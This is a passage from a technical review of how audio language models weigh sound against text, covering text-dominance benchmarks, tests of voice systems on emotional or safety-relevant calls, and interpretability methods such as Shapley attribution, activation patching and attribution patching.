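Billa then varied the prompt for Gemini on the English and Japanese items. The usual warning gave a TDR of 19.0%. Telling the model to completely ignore the transcript lowered the TDR to 7.9%, and calling the transcript "deliberately corrupted" lowered it to 3.8%.

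The effect of calling the transcript corrupted is hard to interpret. When there are only two options, a model given this warning can choose the one the transcript doesn't support without using the recording. Running the same prompt without audio would show how often this happens.

Gemini's TDR rose to 33.0% when it was required to transcribe the recording before answering. Billa suggests that transcribing reinforces the model's reliance on text. But Gemini may have copied the supplied transcript instead of transcribing the recording, and this prompt also left out one of the two warnings in the usual version. The standard output format put the answer first, so if Billa kept it here, Gemini could not have written a transcript before answering.

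Billa compared two ways of fine-tuning Ultravox on conflicts. One updated only the adapter between the audio encoder and the text model. The other used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices, on the text model's attention layers. The training data was half conflicts about numbers and adjectives and half matching transcripts, and the tests used conflicts about times and negation.

| Ultravox | TDR (%) | Accuracy, recording only (%) | Accuracy, recording and matching transcript (%) |
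|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4 | 80.1 | 85.3 |
| Adapter trained | 75.9 | 53.8 | 84.5 |
| Text model trained | 25.5 | 56.3 | 86.2 |

Billa concludes that the choice between sound and text depends more on the text model than on the audio path. The adapter result is weak evidence for this, because training the adapter left the model performing close to chance when given only recordings. A model that can't use the recording has to rely mostly on the transcript.

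After the text model was trained, the model's answers followed the recording in about three quarters of conflicts, although only 56.3% of its answers were correct when it had the recording alone. It may have learned a shortcut. In the published prompts, only conflicting transcripts carry a warning that they may contain errors. If the same was true of the training prompts, the model could have learned to reject the content of any transcript with that warning. However, nearly all of the improvement was in the five European languages, and this shortcut should also work in Chinese unless the model reads Chinese poorly. Every training prompt included a transcript, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy on recordings alone.

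### Emotions and everyday sounds

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, LISTEN, focuses on emotion rather than the spoken words that ALME covers. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions in four conditions: neutral words in a voice whose emotion varies, words and voice that agree, words and voice that conflict, and wordless sounds such as laughs and sighs. In the first three conditions, models receive the transcript, the recording or both. When words and voice conflict, the correct label is the emotion in the words if the model receives only the transcript, and the emotion in the voice otherwise. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy alongside the score for always choosing the most common label in the recordings.

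| Condition | Transcript (%) | Recording (%) | Both (%) | Commonest label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 96.6 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 16.9 |
| Words and voice agree | 38.8 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 26.5 |
| Words and voice conflict | 31.8 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 39.0 |
| No words | – | 15.7 | – | 32.6 |

The 96.6% is less impressive than it looks, because the right answer for a neutral transcript is always "neutral".

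Chen and colleagues conclude that models rely on words much more than on voice. The clearest support comes from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose accuracy in the neutral condition fell from 34.0% to 19.8% when it received the transcript along with the recording, although the transcript only repeated words already in the recording. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in the same comparison.

The conflict condition supports the conclusion less well. If text dominated, adding the transcript should have lowered accuracy, but it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 36.9% to 42.6%. The gain is uncertain because this condition has only 381 questions. The clips come from sarcastic television dialogue, and the models answered "ridicule" or "frustration" for a large share of them, so they may have recognised the sarcasm without identifying the emotion behind it. When there are no words, competing words can't explain the models'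 low scores (15.7% to 22.7%), which suggest that the models have difficulty recognising emotion from sound.

In *When Audio and Text Disagree*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond when a written description accompanies the sound. Their benchmark, MCR-Bench, has 3,000 samples, with questions about everyday sounds, emotion in television dialogue, and non-verbal vocal sounds. Each clip comes with a description that matches the sound, contradicts it, or is irrelevant to it.

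On everyday sounds, Qwen2-Audio was right 87.5% of the time without a description, 100% with a faithful one, 75.5% with an irrelevant one and 1.5% with a contradictory one. Irrelevant text lowered accuracy by only 12 points, so most of the drop with contradictory descriptions came from what they claimed. With contradictory descriptions, six of the seven models fell to 0.1% or less on emotion. Audio Flamingo 2 kept 15.9% on emotion and 35.3% on everyday sounds, but only 1.3% on vocal sounds.

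Wang and colleagues also report a Text Influence Rate of 98.3% for Qwen2-Audio when everyday sounds are paired with contradictory descriptions. They define the rate as the share of all samples on which the text turned a right answer into a wrong one. Under that definition it couldn't exceed 87.5%, the share of answers that were right without a description. A rate of 98.3% is possible if the denominator includes only those right answers.

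Asking Qwen2-Audio to prioritize the audio raised its accuracy with contradictory descriptions only from 1.5% to 1.8%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 mismatched samples raised it to 42.1%, but accuracy with faithful descriptions fell from 100% to 90.9%. On vocal sounds, which the training data did not include, accuracy with contradictory descriptions rose only from 11.8% to 17.7%.

### Poor hearing, obedience or trust

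A model may follow the text because it can't make out the sound, because it takes the text as an instruction, or because it has good reason to trust the text.

Measuring accuracy on the recording alone is the obvious way to check whether a model perceives the audio poorly. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, did this for six open-weight models before looking for suppressed information. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 followed the text in 78.3% of emotion conflicts, but it identified the emotion from the voice alone only 9.9% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from guessing, so its TDR is not evidence that text overrode information from the audio. Qwen2-Audio identified the emotion in 54.1% of recordings and followed the text in 98.7% of conflicts, so poor audio perception is a much less likely explanation. Phi-4-multimodal passed the check with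 13.5% accuracy, but this is too close to chance to be strong evidence that it can recognise emotion from the voice.

Some measures of sensitivity to sound can't replace this check. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models detect acoustic differences but don't rely on them, partly because a sensitivity score is often above 60%. The score measures whether a model's correctness changes between clips where voice and words agree and clips where they conflict, not whether its answer changes. A model that answers "happy" to happy words in both a happy and a sad voice gets one answer right and one wrong, which counts as sensitivity, so a model that always answered from the words alone would score 100%.

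An experimenter can test for obedience by making the written claim true. Xiong and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-Audio, which named the emotion correctly 93.6% of the time when the prompt stated it and at most 2.9% of the time when the prompt was misleading. The model therefore could and did name emotions, and its answers followed the prompt in both cases. Obedience would produce this pattern, but so would an inability to detect the emotion in the audio.

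Instructions also affect what counts as a mistake. ALME tells models to answer based on the recording. MCR-Bench tells them that the description may be accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant and leaves its use to the model's discretion, so a model that follows the description does not violate its instructions. Many of the MCR-Bench descriptions also answer the question directly. For example, a question about whether people are speaking comes with the description "There are no people speaking".

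Trusting the text can even be the best policy. Suppose a model hears a detail correctly with probability $h$, a transcript is correct with probability $t$, their errors are independent, and there are two equally likely options. When the two disagree, the odds in favour of the recording are

$$\frac{h(1-t)}{t(1-h)}.$$

These odds favour the recording only if $h$ is greater than $t$. A model that hears correctly 93% of the time, roughly GPT-4o's accuracy in ALME, should follow a transcript that it estimates to be 95% reliable. Every conflicting transcript in ALME is wrong, but the model cannot infer this from a warning that the transcript "may" contain errors. An instruction to answer from the recording does not make the transcript irrelevant either, because a good transcript is also evidence of what the recording contains.

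The comparison between two texts rules out the possibility that the model is generally unable to discount a doubtful transcript. It doesn't rule out that the model reasonably trusts the transcript when the audio is unclear, because replacing the audio with text removes that uncertainty. The Whisper transcript contains a plain "three", while a model given the audio may be unsure whether the word was "three" or "two". A stricter control would use a competing transcript that is wrong as often as the model's own speech recognition, and tell the model how often that is.

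### Newer systems

The models in ALME, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. Tests of more recent systems show that the problem persists, but they differ too much from ALME to show whether TDR has fallen. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026), four real-time voice systems ended a welfare call as routine in all five runs with a crying caller, just as they did with a calm one.

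The broadest recent evidence is Mangla's September 2026 test of 28 systems, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, gpt-realtime-2.1 and Qwen3.8-Omni. When something in the sound called for a protective action, the systems still carried out the routine request 41% of the time. On ordinary calls, they took an unnecessary protective action 12% of the time. The 23 systems that could also work from a transcript took unsafe routine actions less often when they heard the call than when they read it, by 12 percentage points.

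Mangla also asked each system separately what it could hear. In one scenario, a medical monitor beeps in the background while a customer agrees to have the power disconnected. All four leading systems identified the beeping when asked, but three scheduled the disconnection. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise these four systems' average score by 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale, and perfect decisions by 0.28. However, a system that identifies a sound when asked may not have picked it up while handling the call.

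The systems may also have needed instructions on how to use the sound. The leading systems gained 0.33 more from the call audio than a words-only pipeline did when the prompt stated how to respond to an emotional caller, but had no detectable advantage when the prompt left this out.

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) checks, for each item, whether a model's wrong reply comes from failing to recognise the speaker's emotion or from not knowing how to respond to it. The model hears an utterance and chooses the more suitable of two replies. In separate tests, it names the speaker's emotion, and it chooses a reply after being told the emotion in writing. If it passes both tests but chooses the wrong reply from the audio, neither failure explains the error. The labels for single utterances are questionable, though, because the median person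 chose the intended reply only 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On longer conversations, people scored between 87.5% and 93.9%.

### Dividing the credit between sound and text

Accuracy can't show whether a model used the sound on a question it got wrong. Another approach uses Shapley values, which in game theory divide the credit for an outcome among the players who contributed to it. Here, the players are parts of the input, and the outcome is the logit of the model's answer.

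Suppose the logit for "bell" is 0 without any input, 1 with only the sound, 2 with only the text and 5 with both. The sound adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes after the text, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. The text adds 2 or 4, so its value is 3. The two values sum to the full 5, but they don't show the interaction separately. Sound and text together add 2 more than the sum of their individual effects, and each Shapley value includes half of that.

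With $n$ parts, the value of part $j$ is its average contribution over every possible order:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all parts, $S$ is a set of parts already present and $f$ is the resulting logit.

In *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, Morais and Fuentes (2025) adapted MM-SHAP, a version of this method for models of images and text, to audio. They cut each waveform into as many segments as there were text tokens, then silenced segments and masked tokens in different combinations. Because $n$ parts have $2^n$ subsets, too many to test in full, they averaged over a sample of random orders. To get the audio share, they summed the absolute Shapley values of the audio segments over every token of the answer, then divided by the same sum for all parts.

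On multiple-choice questions about music, Qwen-Audio was more accurate than MU-LLaMA, a model built for music, but relied more on text. Qwen-Audio was right 47% of the time with an audio share of 0.21, while MU-LLaMA was right 32% of the time with an audio share of 0.47.

The questions are one likely reason. Morais and Fuentes cite earlier work showing that a text model can often eliminate two of the four options as unrelated and reach 50% by guessing between the others. Skill with text therefore raises accuracy more than skill with audio. MU-LLaMA's balanced share may not show that it uses the audio well, either. Each input has equal numbers of audio and text parts, so a model whose answers shifted at random whenever any part was missing would also have a share near 0.5. Comparing two models that differ in encoder, text model and training also can't establish a general relationship between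 accuracy and audio share.

The sound can decide a model's answer even when the audio share is low. Suppose the text adds 8 to the logits of both "bell" and "trumpet", and the sound adds 2 to "bell" alone. The audio share for "bell" is only 20%, but the sound is the reason "bell" scores higher than "trumpet". Qwen-Audio may have used the sound in a similar way when it answered a question about a sound effect. The positive audio contributions to the word "bell" in its answer lined up with the part of the recording where the bell rings. Morais and Fuentes found the same pattern in other questions about single sounds, though they had only 13 such questions in all.

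The audio share also depends on the task. When Morais and Fuentes asked Qwen-Audio to describe clips instead of choosing an option, its audio share rose to 0.73 (the paper prints "0.73%", which would be a fall). Much of a multiple-choice answer repeats words from the question and options, so the method inevitably attributes those words to the text. The method also silences segments of the audio, and the silence itself can affect the output.

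## Activation patching between paired inputs

A model's answers can show that a sound affected the outcome, but not which part of the network carried the effect. Activation patching tests whether a particular part carried it by copying that part's internal state from one run into another and measuring how much the answer changes. The two runs use a minimal pair of inputs, and the experiment can only detect effects of the differences between those inputs.

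### Copying a state from one run to another

Take the two recordings of "I'm on the third floor", one in a frightened voice and one in a calm voice, each followed by the question of whether the speaker sounds frightened. By convention, the frightened recording is the clean input and the calm one is the corrupted input, although nothing is wrong with the calm recording. Testing one attention head takes four steps:

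1. Run the model on the clean input and store the head's output.
2. Run the model on the corrupted input and record the probability of "yes".
3. Run the corrupted input again, but replace the head's output with the stored one and let all later layers continue from there.
4. Record the probability of "yes" again and compare it with the two unaltered runs.

The experimenter then repeats steps 3 and 4 for every other component of interest. The copied state can range from one neuron at one position to the residual stream at many positions.

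The recovery rate expresses the result as a fraction of the difference between the two unaltered runs:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the probability of "yes" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.30 in the corrupted run and 0.75 after patching, then $R = 0.45/0.60 = 0.75$. The rate can be below 0 or above 1. The rates of different components don't have to add up to 1, because one component's effect can pass through another.

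The recovery rate becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Suppose the clean probability is 0.32, the corrupted one is 0.30 and the patched one is 0.33. The recovery rate is then 1.5. A change of 0.01 in the patched probability moves it by 0.5, compared with about 0.02 in the first example. A few such pairs can dominate an average. Experimenters can prevent this by requiring a minimum gap between the clean and corrupted probabilities, or by averaging the numerator and denominator separately before dividing.

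### Restoring a state or breaking one

Denoising copies a clean state into the corrupted run, and noising copies a corrupted state into the clean run. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other.

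Suppose head A detects a raised pitch, head B detects a tremor, and a later head C uses their outputs to push the answer towards "yes". The table shows what happens when the experimenter patches head A alone.

| | Clean A in the calm run | Calm A in the frightened run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No change | "Yes" disappears |
| C needs either A or B | "Yes" returns | No change |

Denoising misses head A if C needs both signals, and noising misses it if either is enough.

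Sufficiency also has a narrow meaning here. Restoring C brings back "yes" in both cases, but only because C's stored output already reflects the clean outputs of A and B, which C needs to detect the fear.

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of exchanging it, usually by replacing its activation with zero or with an average over many inputs. It needs no second input but removes everything the component does. If ablating a head ruins answers about fear, the head may have carried information about the voice or helped the model understand the question. Patching between the frightened and calm recordings separates these possibilities better, because the question is the same in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend patching over ablation in most situations. They also consider an average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for an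 activation.

In *From Semantics to Readout*, Ma, Sang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to state when a sound occurs, then applied a mild form of ablation. At one layer, they removed only the update the layer adds to selected audio tokens. They scored answers by intersection over union (IoU), the time the predicted and correct intervals share divided by the total time they cover. When they removed the updates inside the time window the model would otherwise have named, IoU fell by more than 0.05 on 39.0% of 100 questions. Removing the same number of randomly chosen updates caused a drop that large on 13.0%.

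These figures come from layer 16, where the gap was the largest of the 28 layers, so they probably overstate the typical effect. Removing the updates from every audio token did slightly less damage, at 32.0%. With 100 questions, the difference could be chance, but a mismatch between altered and unaltered tokens may also have caused part of the harm.

### Tracing sound through five models

Chen, Huang and Lee used denoising to find where sound enters the text side of five models: DeSTA2, DeSTA2.5, Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral. Their clean inputs were recordings from SAKURA, a dataset with questions about the animal in a recording or the speaker's emotion, gender or language, and their corrupted inputs were silent clips. Each prompt listed the possible answers and ended with the start of a reply, such as "The speaker's gender is", so that the next token would give the answer. They measured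 the recovery rate of the correct answer's probability. They excluded clips that the model got wrong, clips that it still got right when given silence, and clips for which silence did not lower the correct answer's probability.

The layer-wise experiment replaced the residual stream at all text positions in one layer and left the audio positions as they were in the silent run. The recovery rate therefore measures how much useful information had reached the text positions by that layer. In the DeSTA models, it rose gradually and levelled off after about layer 15 for most attributes. In the Qwen models, it stayed near zero through the early layers and then rose sharply at around layers 18 to 31. Voxtral reached its maximum earlier than either family, most clearly on emotion and gender.

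Chen, Huang and Lee conclude that the Qwen models process sound and text independently for most of their depth. The near-zero rates support this less strongly than the conclusion implies, because after an early patch the later layers still read from audio positions that contain silence, which could overwrite a small amount of information that had already reached the text. A complementary test would be to insert silent states at the audio positions of a clean run, one layer at a time. The layer after which the insertion stops harming the answer would show when the model has finished reading the audio.

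They also suggest that developers could save computation by treating the early layers of such models as text-only. But those layers also transform the audio vectors, and patching only text positions cannot show whether the model needs those transformations.

The token-wise experiment replaced the residual stream at one text position at a time. In all five models, recovery was highest at the last token. A smaller peak appeared in the middle layers at the words that name the possible answers, for animals in the Qwen models and for languages in DeSTA and Voxtral. Chen, Huang and Lee suggest that these words prompt the model to retrieve the relevant information from the audio.

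Part of the last-token peak is guaranteed, because the next token depends only on the final vector at the answer position, so restoring that vector in the last layer always gives a recovery rate of 1. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* makes the same point about a text model. The informative findings are the depth at which recovery at the last token begins to rise and how much information passes through other text positions before reaching it.

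### Silence as the corrupted input

Chen, Huang and Lee argue that silence is a neutral baseline that removes the acoustic information, preserves the number of audio tokens, and avoids unusual inputs that could make the model hallucinate. *TAD* (2026), a method for reducing hallucinations, relies on a similar assumption. It uses a model's predictions on an all-zero waveform to approximate what the model would predict from text and language habits alone.

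The claim about token counts is sound, but the claim of neutrality is doubtful, because silence switched about as many answers as noise did in tests by Li, Lin and Lee. *MECAT* (2025), a benchmark for audio understanding, includes several models' descriptions of silent clips. For one clip, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B reported someone saying "I'm gonna be a daddy", while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech. That example includes none of the five models in the patching study, but it shows that a model can respond to a silent clip as if it contained speech.

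Silence also removes more than the attribute being tested. When the question is about gender, a state from the clean run carries the words, the voice and evidence that someone is speaking. Restoring that state might raise the probabilities of both "male" and "female" because the question now makes sense, and the recovery rate would include this increase as if it were recovered information about gender.

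Excluding the clips a model answered correctly from silence can also skew the results. A model will tend to give the same answer whenever a silent clip comes with the same question. If that answer is "male", the exclusions remove most of the male voices, and the gender results then mainly describe female ones. The paper does not report how many clips of each kind remained. Pairing male and female recordings of the same sentence would avoid this, and would also limit the patch to differences between the voices.

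Evidence from vision suggests that the choice of corrupted input matters. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of corrupted image in BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. One kind changed one thing in the original, such as replacing a puppy lying on grass with a goat, and the other added random noise. Patching with the paired images identified the middle MLP layers as important, while patching with the noisy images identified only the last. The researchers consider the noise results unreliable partly because earlier work had found middle layers important, so the comparison is better evidence that the two methods disagree than that either one is right.

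### From a layer to a single head

Patching all text positions in a layer can show that information has arrived, but not which head brought it. In the notation used earlier, and again leaving out normalisation, the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{0,i} + \sum_{r=1}^{\ell}\Big(\sum_k o_{r,k,i} + m_{r,i}\Big).$$

Replacing $h_{\ell,i}$ replaces every term in this sum. In Qwen2-Audio, a patch after the twentieth layer restores the combined contributions of 640 heads and 20 MLPs at every text position. Comparing neighbouring layers narrows the search to one layer, but a rise in recovery could come from any of that layer's 32 heads or from its MLP. Patching a single position has the same limitation, since that position's vector is also a sum over all earlier components.

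To test one head, an experimenter has to replace only its output $o_{\ell,k,i}$ and leave the other terms as they were in the corrupted run. The resulting change in the answer combines the head's direct effect with its effect through later components. Path patching can separate these effects because it passes the altered output to only one chosen later component.

### Changing the question instead of the sound

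Patching can also trace context-driven behaviour if the two inputs share a recording but differ in their text. Ma and colleagues did this with their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni. The clean and corrupted questions asked for the times of different events in the recording, such as a dog barking and a car horn. They tested whether patching a state from the clean run into the corrupted run would make the model give the time of the event in the clean question.

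They measured this with a ShiftScore. If $\hat{Y}$ is the interval the model gives after patching, and $Y_{\text{clean}}$ and $Y_{\text{corr}}$ are the correct intervals for the two events, then

$$S = \mathrm{IoU}(\hat{Y}, Y_{\text{clean}}) - \mathrm{IoU}(\hat{Y}, Y_{\text{corr}}).$$

Suppose the dog barks from 2 to 4 seconds and the horn sounds from 7 to 9. If the patched answer is 2 to 5 seconds, it shares two of three seconds with the barking and none with the horn, so the score is 0.67. A second version of the score uses only the start time, with a tolerance of one second.

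Ma and colleagues patched two places in the prompt, the phrase that names the event and the last token. Inserting an averaged state at the phrase moved the start time towards the clean event in the early and middle layers. The effect then dropped sharply, and the scores turned negative in later layers. At the last token, the start-time score was weak or negative through most layers and became sharply positive only in the final ones. These results are consistent with the model first representing the requested event at the phrase and later moving the relevant information to the last token.

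The negative scores do not show that a patch pushed the model towards the wrong event, because the ShiftScore does not subtract the score of the unpatched run. That score will usually be negative, since the unpatched run answers a question about the other event. If the model says 7 to 8 seconds without any patch, the score is already −0.5, and a patch with no effect leaves it there. The recovery rate avoids this problem because it is 0 when a patch has no effect.

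The last-token patch affected the start time more than the full interval. Clips last about ten seconds, so a single digit can nearly determine the start time. The model then generates the rest of the interval while the prompt still contains the question about the other event. The results also come from favourable cases, since Ma and colleagues used only the 100 of 254 suitable pairs on which the model answered the clean question best and by the widest margin over the corrupted one.

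### Tracing a spoken fact

Modica and colleagues used a similar procedure, under the name causal mediation analysis, to compare how SpiritLM recalls facts from written and spoken prompts. They started with about 1,000 factual statements, such as "The capital of Italy is", and produced spoken versions with a speech synthesiser. They kept the ones that SpiritLM completed correctly or nearly so. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject, "Italy". They then restored one clean state at a time and measured the indirect effect, which is the numerator of the recovery rate:

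$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

With written prompts, the strongest effects were at the subject in the early and middle layers and at the last token in the upper layers, almost exactly as in the text model SpiritLM was built from. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, although some remained around the subject.

The smaller effects do not necessarily mean that speech uses a different mechanism. The indirect effect is a raw difference in probability, so it depends on how confident the model was and how much the noise lowered its confidence. If the answer's probability is 0.90 on the clean input, 0.30 with noise and 0.75 after restoration, the indirect effect is 0.45. With 0.40, 0.20 and 0.35 it is only 0.15, but the recovery rate, which is the share of the lost probability that is restored, is 0.75 in both cases. A spoken name also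 occupies many short speech tokens, and restoring one of them may bring back only a fraction of the name. Modica and colleagues say that they cannot rule out noise in the experiment or problems in matching speech tokens to text tokens.

Random noise has its own problems. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of corrupting prompts in a study of factual recall in the text model GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject's vectors gave a patching effect whose peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high as the peak from swapping the subject for another, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. A spoken version of the swap would replace "Italy" with another country in the same voice.

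### Approximating many patches with gradients

Patching one component at a time is slow. Testing each of Qwen2-Audio's 1,024 heads at each of 200 positions would take 204,800 runs per pair of inputs. Models have far more neurons than heads. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in the text model Chinchilla 70B for a 1,024-token prompt.

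Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Let $M$ be the quantity that measures the answer, such as the logit difference, and let $a$ be the activation of one component. The gradient of $M$ with respect to $a$ is the rate at which $M$ changes when $a$ changes slightly. Multiplying it by the full difference between the clean and corrupted activations estimates the effect of the patch:

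$$\Delta M \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a = a_{\text{corr}}}.$$

Attribution patching approximates activation patching using activations from two forward passes and all the gradients from one backward pass. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy apply this approximation to the connections between components.

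The estimate assumes the network behaves linearly near the corrupted run. According to Nanda, this works reasonably well for small changes, such as patching one head's output, but badly for patching the whole residual stream.

Attribution patching can miss a real effect. Suppose an activation $a$ has no effect on the answer until it reaches 1, and then the effect rises by 1 for every unit. The activation is 0 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean run, so patching changes the answer by 3. But the gradient at 0 is 0, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

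The integrated-gradients version takes the gradient at several points between the two activations and averages them:

$$\Delta M \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})^{\top}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a = a_{\text{corr}} + \frac{s-1/2}{n}(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})}.$$

With four points in the example, at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the gradients are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.75, and multiplying it by 4 gives the correct effect of 3. With enough points, the estimate approaches the exact result of patching that component alone, but each component needs a separate series of runs. Moving many components along the path together takes fewer runs, though the estimates may then differ from the exact effects.

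Kramár and colleagues found two common cases in which the simple version misses important components. In the first, a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, so a small change has almost no effect even though a full replacement could redirect the head. In the second, a component's direct effect on the answer nearly cancels its effect through later layers, so a small error in either estimate can make the component look unimportant.

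Attribution patching can also rank a component too high, for example if its effect levels off soon after the corrupted value. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the scores only to decide what to test first, then patch the top-ranked components exactly. This removes false positives but cannot find components that the ranking missed. They also patch random groups of the lower-ranked components to put a statistical limit on how large any missed effects could be.

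### Token alignment and the choice of metric

Patching by position assumes that the same position plays the same role in both runs. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026), a study of text models reading computer code, used 45 sets of snippets built so that every change took up the same number of tokens in all four models. This is harder with sound, because even if two recordings of a sentence have equal length, the word "third" may fall on different audio tokens if one speaker pauses. Patching only text positions is safer, provided the experimenter matches each text token to its counterpart when the clips differ in length.

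Misalignment may explain a puzzling result from Peng and Nuchged, who patched states in both directions between recordings with different tones of voice. When they patched the answer position in layer 26 of a Qwen model and layer 25 of Phi-4, the two directions shifted the output in opposite ways, as expected. The same patch in layer 1 had almost no effect. When they patched every position instead, the shifts were less consistent and sometimes went the wrong way.

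Peng and Nuchged say this is expected when a patch replaces many states. But if two runs have the same tokens in the same places, replacing every position in one layer must reproduce the other run's next-token prediction exactly, because the later layers receive nothing else. Unequal recording lengths are a more likely explanation.

The choice of metric can change the results too. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the probabilities of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.75 from the first example correspond to logit differences of 2.20, −0.85 and 1.10. The recovery rate computed from these differences is 0.64 instead of 0.75.

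Both methodological papers favour the logit difference, partly because probabilities can hide components that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 small, the correct answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The probability metric missed a head known to harm performance, but the logit difference detected it. The recovery rates of Chen, Huang and Lee use probabilities, so they could miss such components whenever silence makes the correct answer very unlikely.

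The logit difference can also mislead by making damage to the model look like partial recovery. If the difference is +2 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, a patch that only damages the model and makes both answers equally likely gives a recovery rate of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the correct and incorrect answers separately.

### Hybrid states and redundant components

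A patched run combines states that might never occur together. In the layer-wise experiment on the five audio models, the text positions contained evidence of a voice while the audio positions contained silence. The model may behave unusually in such a run, and we may then learn little from its answer about how it normally works.

Zhang and Nanda found evidence of this problem in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Some attention heads copy the right name, and others control where those heads attend. When the corrupted sentence contained a different name, restoring the controlling heads' outputs recovered the full logit difference (a recovery rate of 1.04). When it contained random noise instead, the recovery rate was only 0.49, and the copying heads did not return to their normal attention. Natural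 pairs reduce this risk, but the patched run is still a mixture of two inputs.

Redundant components, such as two heads that carry the same information about a frightened voice, can also make an important head look unimportant. Some heads become active only when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which such backup components replaced about 70% of a lost contribution, so a head that normally adds 1 to a logit would appear to add only 0.3.

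Restoring clean states in the corrupted run can reveal heads that are each sufficient, and replacing several heads together can reveal a group that is jointly necessary. But testing every combination is impractical, because 1,024 heads already form 523,776 pairs.

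## Scoring attention heads by their dependence on sound

Patching every combination of heads is impractical, so researchers usually score all the heads first and then intervene on the highest-ranked ones. A grounding score is any number that measures how much a component depends on the acoustic signal. Published definitions differ, and two scores can pick out almost entirely different heads in the same model, partly because "dependence on sound" can mean at least three things.

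### Attention, change and effect

Suppose a model receives the alarm recording and is asked whether there is an emergency. A head may attend to the audio tokens, produce a different output when silence replaces the alarm, or affect the answer, but none of these properties guarantees either of the others.

The reason lies in how a head works. Leaving out normalisation, its output at position $i$ is

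$$o_i = \sum_j A[i,j]\,W h_j,$$

where $A[i,j]$ is the attention weight on position $j$, $h_j$ is the residual stream there, and $W$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. An attention score uses only the weights $A$. The output also depends on the vectors $h_j$, and the answer depends on what later components do with the output. The table gives four imaginary heads.

| Head | Attention on the audio | Output changes with the sound | Output affects the answer |
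|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to the first audio token whatever the sound | High | No | No |
| Reads alarm information that another head copied to a text token | None | Yes | Yes |
| Copies the alarm's pitch, which no later component uses | High | Yes | No |
| Makes the model answer "yes" or "no" and not in a full sentence | None | No | Yes |

A head that attends to the first audio token regardless of the sound shows a version of a common pattern called an attention sink, in which many heads put a large share of their attention on an early token that carries little information about the input. Conversely, a head can depend entirely on the recording without attending to it. For example, if an earlier head has copied information about the alarm to the word "emergency" in the question, a later head can get that information by attending to the word.

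One run is enough to measure a head's attention weights. Measuring how the head's behaviour changes with the sound requires at least two runs with different sounds, and measuring its effect on the answer requires an intervention such as patching or ablation.

### A sound share from four inputs

The four-input design can separate changes due to sound from changes due to text. A head's output is a vector, so the experimenter reduces it to one number, for example by measuring how far it points in the direction that favours "yes" over "no". Let $a(s,t)$ be this number, the head's activation, for sound $s$ and text $t$, where $s$ and $t$ are each 1 or 2.

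The sound effect $S$ is the change from sound 1 to sound 2, averaged over the two texts. The text effect $C$ is the change from text 1 to text 2, averaged over the two sounds:

$$S = \tfrac12\big[a(2,1)-a(1,1)+a(2,2)-a(1,2)\big],$$

$$C = \tfrac12\big[a(1,2)-a(1,1)+a(2,2)-a(2,1)\big].$$

The interaction $I$ measures how much the effect of the sound differs between the two texts:

$$I = \tfrac12\big[a(2,2)-a(1,2)-a(2,1)+a(1,1)\big].$$

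This is half the interaction defined earlier. The factor of one half puts all three effects on the same scale, so that $S^2+C^2+I^2$ equals the sum of the squared deviations of the four activations from their mean. The sound share is then the fraction of this variation that comes from the average effect of the sound:

$$\text{sound share} = \frac{S^2}{S^2+C^2+I^2}.$$

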